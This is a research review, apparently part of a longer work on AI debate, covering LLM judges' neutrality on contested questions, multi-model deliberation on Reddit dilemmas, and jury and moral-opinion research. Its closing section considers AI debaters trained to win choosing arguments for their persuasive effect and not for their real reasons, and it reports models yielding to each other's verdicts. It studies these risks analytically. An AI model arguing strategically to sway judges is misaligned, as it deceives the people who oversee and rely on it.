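If a judge's own opinion can decide a debate, it matters what the judge does on questions where people disagree. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 such questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, politics, customs, taste and unsolved scientific problems. Where the researchers had enough human answers, they mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer.

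The study tested five models in three roles. In the first, a model answered the question itself and could call it debatable. In the second, it acted as a judge and compared two short statements, one for each side. In the third, it judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. Both kinds of judge could declare a tie. The debate judge read each debate twice, with the order of the sides reversed the second time, to limit order effects.

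The table shows how often two of the models gave a neutral answer or called a tie.

| Questions | Haiku: asked directly | Haiku: two statements | Haiku: debate | GPT-4o: asked directly | GPT-4o: two statements | GPT-4o: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 40% | 3% | 1% | 84% | 39% | 30% |
| Personal conflicts from Reddit | 79% | 26% | 4% | 73% | 11% | 21% |
| Political and social controversies | 90% | 1% | 11% | 94% | 18% | 28% |
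| Matters of taste | 85% | 6% | 27% | 97% | 22% | 63% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates for Carro and colleagues, read debates on 43 moral dilemmas in both orders and called only one tie in 86 verdicts. The judge's instructions in the earlier sincerity experiment didn't offer a tie, but this result suggests that the model would seldom have called one.

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate doesn't preserve neutrality. Most of their results support this, but the models also became less neutral when they only compared two statements (middle columns). On politics and taste, both models declared more ties after a full debate than after reading the statements alone. So the request to compare two sides may reduce neutrality more than the debate itself does. On personal conflicts, the smallest Llama model even gave neutral verdicts more often after a debate (60%) than when it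 answered directly (45%).

When Haiku instead scored each statement separately from 0 to 10, it gave both sides the same mark in 60% of the moral dilemmas. The same model could rate two statements equally and still name a winner when it saw them together. This might be a reason to have judges score arguments separately, although equal marks could also mean that the judge gives most well-written arguments the same high mark. Radharapu and colleagues found that their judges tended to give high marks and to give weight to how well a statement was reasoned and presented.

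How neutral a model seems also depends on which answers it can choose from. GPT-4o gave a neutral answer to 84% of the moral dilemmas when "debatable" was an option, and to 30% when it wasn't.

A good judge would not necessarily call more ties. A 60–40 split among people doesn't show that both sides are equally right, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers may want AI systems to take a position on some disputed questions. But a judge that names a winner in nearly every debate will train debaters to treat one answer as better, even on questions where people disagree. In a comparison with human answers, the judges that took sides more consistently matched the split in people's answers less closely.

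Changing the debaters made little difference to how often a judge called a tie. Radharapu and colleagues infer that judges keep their initial stance whoever is arguing. The tie rate alone can't establish this, because a judge could call the same number of ties and still pick different winners. Carro and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence, because the judge kept choosing the same side.

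### Discussion without a winner

AI systems can also argue about values without competing for a judge's vote. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models discuss 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models were told to find the correct verdict. They had no assigned sides, and nobody named a winner.

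Each model chose from five verdicts, such as "the writer was at fault", "nobody was at fault" and "everyone was at fault". In the simultaneous format, two models answered independently. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table shows how often they agreed immediately and how often each model changed its first verdict, as shares of all 1,000 conflicts.

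| Models | Agreed immediately | Changed their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed on 464 conflicts. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them and GPT in only six. GPT might have had the better arguments, but it was also the model most inclined to say that the writer was not at fault, which was its first verdict in about 80% of cases. Because GPT rarely changed its verdict, the verdict the two models agreed on was usually GPT's.

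Results from a second format suggest that GPT's refusal had little to do with the strength of its position. Here the models took turns, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. They agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT did. GPT rarely gave up a verdict it had already stated, but readily adopted one it read before answering.

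Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated both tendencies with a statistical model that controlled for the dilemma and each AI system's usual preferences. GPT's odds of giving a verdict were 8.7 times as high when it saw one other system give that verdict in the current round, enough to raise a 20% chance to about 68%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and only 1.05 for Claude. GPT's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, compared with 4.5 times for Claude and 2.8 times for Gemini.

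The discussions also changed which values the models cited. GPT more often appealed to personal autonomy and consent, while Claude and Gemini more often appealed to empathy and constructive dialogue. The overlap between the values two models cited rose by 30–60% when they moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6–17% when they continued to disagree. The models may have persuaded each other about which values mattered most. But a model might also adopt another's verdict first and its reasons afterwards, and the strong effect of speaking order makes this hard to rule out.

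Agreement also depended partly on the instructions. When the researchers asked the models to give more weight to reaching consensus, GPT changed its verdict 18 times as often in discussions with Gemini, and the share of these discussions that ended in agreement rose from 82.6% to 92.7%. The conflicts were the same, so the extra agreement is not evidence that the verdicts were better. The researchers ran each experiment only once, which makes the verdict on any single conflict less reliable than the averages over 1,000 conflicts.

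GPT's tendency to keep a stated verdict also makes sincerity harder to test. Researchers need the judge's opinion before the debate, but a judge who has just stated an opinion may defend it more firmly. With an AI judge, they can avoid this by asking one copy for its opinion and showing the debate to another. They would have to ask a human judge some time in advance, or compare that judge with similar people who weren't asked before the debate.

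## How human groups settle questions of value compared with questions of fact

When AI models discussed conflicts from Reddit, they often reached agreement because one of them would not change its position. Human groups can settle disputes in a similar way. Psychologists have studied when a group follows its best argument and when it follows its majority, which depends largely on whether anyone can show the others that an answer is right.

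In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed a scale for group problems. It runs from *intellective* tasks, such as algebra problems, which have a demonstrable answer, to *judgmental* tasks, such as moral and aesthetic decisions, which don't. They argued that the easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members have to favor it before the group adopts it. On mathematics problems, one correct member can be enough, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins", while majorities tend to prevail on matters of judgment.

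The difference can be large. Suppose five people work on a problem separately, and each has a 40% chance of solving it. If one correct member can convince the rest, the group succeeds whenever at least one person has the answer, which happens 92% of the time. If the group needs a majority to have solved the problem on their own, it succeeds only 32% of the time.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

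Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for demonstrating that an answer is correct. These conditions resemble the ones that let Bob expose Alice's false count of primes. The table applies the four conditions to that debate and to the choice between two hospital plans.

| Condition | Counting primes | Hospital plans |
|---|---|---|
| The group agrees on a system for solving the problem | Everyone accepts arithmetic | Nobody has agreed how much the worst-off should count |
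| There is enough information to solve it within that system | The debaters can reach a number the judge can test | The figures are complete, but the weight is missing |
| Members who are wrong can recognize the right answer when they see it | The judge can divide 9 by 3 | The judge can't test whether the right weight is above 1.2 |
| A correct member has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it | Bob can find the false count within the turn limit | Bob has the time and motivation, but nothing to demonstrate |

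The scale separates disputes by whether the participants share a way of settling them, so intellective tasks are not the same as factual questions. "The northern site is better" is an evaluative claim, but once the town has agreed to choose the cheapest site, anyone with the right estimates can demonstrate it. The question in the coin-flip game is factual, but neither debater can demonstrate the answer. Fogelin drew a similar distinction between normal arguments and deep disagreements.

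AI debate may satisfy the last condition better than ordinary groups do. A person who knows the answer might stay quiet or explain it badly. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that people often credit a group's success to correct members showing the others how to solve the problem, but few studies have watched groups closely enough to see whether this happens. In a zero-sum debate, the honest side always has a reason to give its best demonstration.

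But the other side has an equally strong reason to obstruct it. The members of a group solving an algebra problem usually all want the right answer, so someone who sees a mistake in her own work can admit it, whereas a debater who admits a mistake loses. The honest debater therefore has to convince a judge whom an opponent is trying to confuse.

An honest debater can also win by exposing a mistake in the opponent's answer without demonstrating the right one, an advantage of debate that the four conditions leave out. In a value dispute, this helps only if the opponent has made a mistake.

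### Information and social pressure

People in groups change their minds mainly because a fact or argument convinces them, which psychologists call *informational influence*, or because they conform to what other members prefer, which is called *normative influence*. If groups settle value disputes mainly by conforming, we can learn little from their discussions about which arguments are better.

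Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, tested this by giving some groups an intellective issue, where they tried to find the correct answer, and others a judgmental issue, where they tried to decide on the moral or appropriate position. Some groups had to be unanimous, while others could decide by majority.

The researchers then analyzed the discussions and found that members relied more on facts and arguments when deciding the intellective issue, and more on norms and each other's preferences when deciding the judgmental one. The contrast was stronger when the group had to be unanimous, presumably because members then had to win over the last person who disagreed. Preferences also shifted most when a group had to decide the judgmental issue unanimously. Groups that decided this issue by majority were the least satisfied with both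 the discussion and the result.

This supports the worry that value disputes are settled by something other than reasons, but an analysis of what people say can't establish why they change their minds. Someone might be convinced by an argument and then mention that most of the group agrees, or give in to pressure and then repeat the majority's arguments. Garcia's *Disentangling Normative and Informational Influence in Group Decision Making* reports that no laboratory study had manipulated conformity in group decisions. Garcia's studies of jury deliberation therefore compared participants' votes and their ratings of how convincing the evidence was before and after they learned the views of the rest of the group, who were actors. If a participant's vote changes but her rating of the evidence doesn't, she has probably conformed.

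Real majorities exert both kinds of influence. The larger the majority on a jury, the more certain it is to prevail. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong attributes this both to jurors' reluctance to disagree and to the larger faction's ability to offer more arguments. So even when a majority wins by argument, it may win because it has more people to think of arguments.

An AI debate has one advocate for each answer, so neither side starts with a majority, and a judge who decides alone has no colleagues to please. But a debater can still create pressure to conform by citing what most people think. Bob might truthfully tell the judge that 70% of people prefer plan B. Alice can't refute this, and the judge may choose plan B because most people prefer it, without hearing why they do. Alice could answer that a majority's preference doesn't make a plan better, but this may not persuade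 every judge.

Social pressure does not move everyone on moral questions, however. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review evidence that the more people see an attitude as a moral matter, the more they resist group pressure to change it. This can be consistent with Kaplan and Miller's finding that preferences shifted most on a judgmental issue, because people can be asked to choose the appropriate position on something they have no strong convictions about, and may then be willing to go along with the others.

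The same research finds that people with moralized attitudes also resist persuasive arguments. Judges with such attitudes may keep their original opinion no matter what either debater says or how skillfully, as the AI judge seems to have done in Carro and colleagues' debates. The judges most open to persuasion would then be those who have not formed a moral conviction, like the hospital judge who has never thought about how much the worst-off should count.

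### Juries that set punitive damages

Courts award *punitive damages* to punish a defendant, on top of any money that compensates the victim. Setting the amount requires a moral judgment about how badly the defendant behaved and a choice of number, and no number is demonstrably correct.

In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total, all eligible for jury service. Each juror gave a private judgment before deliberating, so the researchers could compare these judgments with the jury's verdict. Some juries chose a dollar amount, and others rated how severely the defendant should be punished.

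Deliberation tended to raise the dollar awards above the median of the jurors' private judgments. In 27% of juries, the final award was at least as high as the largest amount any juror had wanted at the start.

A simple majority effect can't explain this. Suppose six jurors privately favor the following awards:

$100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $800,000, $2,000,000

If the members in the middle prevailed, the award should end up near the median of $400,000. If the jurors averaged their amounts, the single large one would raise the award to $650,000, so averaging could explain some of the increase. But no average of these amounts could reach $2,000,000, and more than a quarter of the juries finished at or above the equivalent point.

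Sunstein and his co-authors attribute the increase to a *rhetorical asymmetry*, meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive in these discussions than arguments for a lower one. If they are right, the larger of two awards would usually win no matter who defended it, as plan B did when the weight the hospital judge assigned was easier to raise than to lower.

Deliberation about severity ratings, by contrast, raised high ratings and lowered low ones, so strict groups became stricter and lenient groups became more lenient. The question's format therefore influenced which way discussion moved people. After discussing a fairly minor offense, one jury might lower its punishment rating while another raised its dollar award. If the arguments for severity lose their advantage when jurors use a different scale, they can't have that advantage simply because they are better reasons.

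Deliberation also made dollar awards larger and more variable. Feigenson's review *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* lists this among the main findings of a book by several of the same researchers, which covers some 20 experiments. Jurors began with shared intuitions about how reprehensible the defendants were, but turned them into very different amounts.

Combining independent judgments should have the opposite effect. If researchers average the awards of six people who have never spoken to one another, the averages vary about 41% as much as individual awards (1/√6). The jurors lost their independence by talking to each other. A developer who wants a reliable verdict on a value question might therefore show the debate to several judges separately and combine their answers before they confer. This would make the verdict more stable but wouldn't correct a bias that all the judges share.

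Exxon helped fund this research and cited it while appealing a $5.3 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so the company had an interest in evidence that juries were erratic. Its involvement is a reason to want independent replication, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Mock jurors also don't have to make a real defendant pay, which might make them more willing to agree to a large number.

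### Moral opinions that gain ground

Jury studies suggest that one side of a value question can have an advantage because of its arguments, but the researchers inferred this advantage from how the discussions turned out. A group of Swedish researchers measured such an advantage separately and used it to predict changes in public opinion.

*Moral argument theory* starts from a difference between liberals and conservatives in the United States. When asked what matters to their moral judgments, both groups accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, but arguments about purity, loyalty and authority matter mainly to conservatives. An opinion supported by the first kind of argument can therefore persuade people in both groups, while an opinion that depends on the second kind will mostly persuade conservatives. Over many conversations, the first opinion should become more common.

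Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, measured an opinion's advantage by showing people statements such as "By law, prayer should not be allowed in public schools." Participants answered yes or no, then ticked the arguments that explained their answer. An argument based on fairness might be that otherwise "someone is denied his or her rights". Participants then ticked the arguments they would expect from someone who had given the opposite answer.

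The score for one participant depends on how many of the four generally accepted kinds of argument they ticked for each side:

Advantage of "yes" = (kinds ticked for "yes" − kinds ticked for "no") / 4

If a participant thinks that fairness, harm and liberty support "yes" but only liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. The researchers average these scores over everyone who judged the statement. The averages could range from −1 to 1 but fell between −0.24 and 0.28, so even on the most one-sided issues, both sides had some moral support.

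Any tendency for people to give their own side more arguments hardly affected the averages. Scores based only on liberals' answers had a correlation of 0.92 with scores based only on conservatives' answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, found similar agreement in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Israel. So people who disagree about an issue can still agree about which arguments each side has.

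The first version of the measure, in 2019, used only harm and fairness. The researchers compared it with 44 years of American polls and found that opinions with an advantage on the measure were more popular among liberals and gained support over time among both liberals and conservatives. Opinions with a larger advantage gained support faster. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives the example of same-sex marriage, which gained support quickly. People defend it by appealing to fairness and oppose it by appealing to authority and purity. Opinion has changed more slowly on euthanasia and on banning pornography, where both sides have strong arguments about harm or fairness.

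The researchers have also used the measure to predict how opinion would change by the next wave of a survey, years later. Eriksson and colleagues regard these successful forecasts as strong evidence that the arguments cause the change. But the forecasts could succeed even if something else caused it. For example, younger people might hold the same opinions for other reasons and gradually replace older people in the polls.

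If discussion causes the change, people who discuss politics more should have moved further. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with two American surveys, one of 4,395 people on 81 moral issues and the other of 17,653 people on 27 issues. Liberals who often talked about politics were more likely to hold the liberal opinion, especially on issues where that opinion had a large argument advantage. Among conservatives, the amount of discussion made little difference. The theory predicts both results, because conservatives who talk mainly to each other hear arguments they accept on both sides. But people chose how much to discuss politics, and those who discuss it often may differ in other ways.

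The most direct evidence is an experiment in which Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments for positions on nine issues (*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*). According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative.

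### Correct opinions or shared premises

These findings count against the claim that persuasive skill alone decides value disputes. An opinion can have an advantage that people on both sides recognize and that lasts for decades, whoever defends it. Honest debaters would benefit if correct opinions had this advantage.

Nothing in the measure refers to correctness, though. The theory needs only that more people accept one kind of argument than another. Suppose opinion X rests entirely on fairness and opinion Y entirely on purity. A population consists of 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and half of each group holds each opinion. Everybody hears an argument for the opinion they don't hold, and 10% switch if it is a kind of argument they accept:

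| Group | Switch from Y to X | Switch from X to Y | Now hold X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5 | 0 | 55 |
| Conservatives | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Opinion X gains five supporters. If conservatives then talk to liberals, they will hear arguments for X more often than arguments for Y and start to move toward X too. If instead everyone accepted purity arguments and only half the population cared about fairness, opinion Y would gain five supporters in the same way. The calculation is the same even if the widely shared premise is a prejudice.

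A defender of debate could reply that people with very different outlooks may accept fairness and harm as reasons because both really do matter morally, just as independent witnesses may agree because they saw the same thing. The growing support for same-sex marriage and for racial and gender equality would then be moral progress, and debate might speed it up. A conservative could answer that loyalty and authority matter too and that liberals fail to appreciate them. On that view, public discussion gradually drives out good reasons because half the audience ignores them, which would produce the same poll results as moral progress.

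The evidence is more informative about honesty's advantage if the right answer is the one the judge would reach after full reflection. A judge who accepts only arguments about fairness and harm will probably move towards the side with more of those arguments as she hears more of the debate, which gives some indication of where reflection would lead her. The theory makes no such prediction for a judge who gives equal weight to every kind of moral argument. Even for the first judge, using this prediction to infer where reflection would lead her assumes that being persuaded in conversation resembles careful reflection.

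The measure also leaves out how much each argument should count. In the hospital example, most people would probably agree that fairness can support either plan, since plan A treats everyone equally and plan B helps those who are worse off. The formula would cancel these two arguments. If half of the participants also thought that preventing harm supports plan B, that plan's average advantage would be 0.125, which is fairly large compared with those of the real issues. But this number wouldn't reflect Alice and Bob's disagreement about which idea of fairness should have priority.

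### What changes when debaters train to win

People who discuss same-sex marriage with friends usually have their own opinion and may offer the arguments that convinced them. But they can also choose arguments for their persuasive effect. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes a study by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, which found that people often appeal to harm strategically in disputes about women's bodily autonomy, such as those over abortion or sex work. They may do so because almost everyone accepts that harm matters.

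AI debaters trained to win would have a much stronger incentive to do this. A debater whose real reason for a position was loyalty could look for a harm the opposing position might cause and talk about that instead. The agreement Vartanova and her colleagues found across populations suggests some limit to this, because people won't accept every argument as support for an opinion. But that limit reflects the arguments people already know, and a debater that searches widely might find new ones.

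Such debaters would also learn what persuades the particular judges who train them. If half the judges were liberal and half conservative, an argument about fairness could persuade any of them, but one about purity could persuade only about half. Training would therefore favor fairness arguments, and positions that depend on purity or loyalty would tend to lose. With only conservative judges, this disadvantage could disappear. Developers who choose a politically mixed panel to be neutral would still favor the premises that all its members share.

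The losing side also has less time to recover in an AI debate than in public discussion. Public opinion on moral issues changes over years, and in that time people hear many speakers, see what happens after a law changes, and can reconsider arguments they once rejected. The judge in an AI debate hears two speakers for a few turns. An opinion that gains support over decades has therefore survived more objections than one that wins a single debate, even if both are argued from the same premises.
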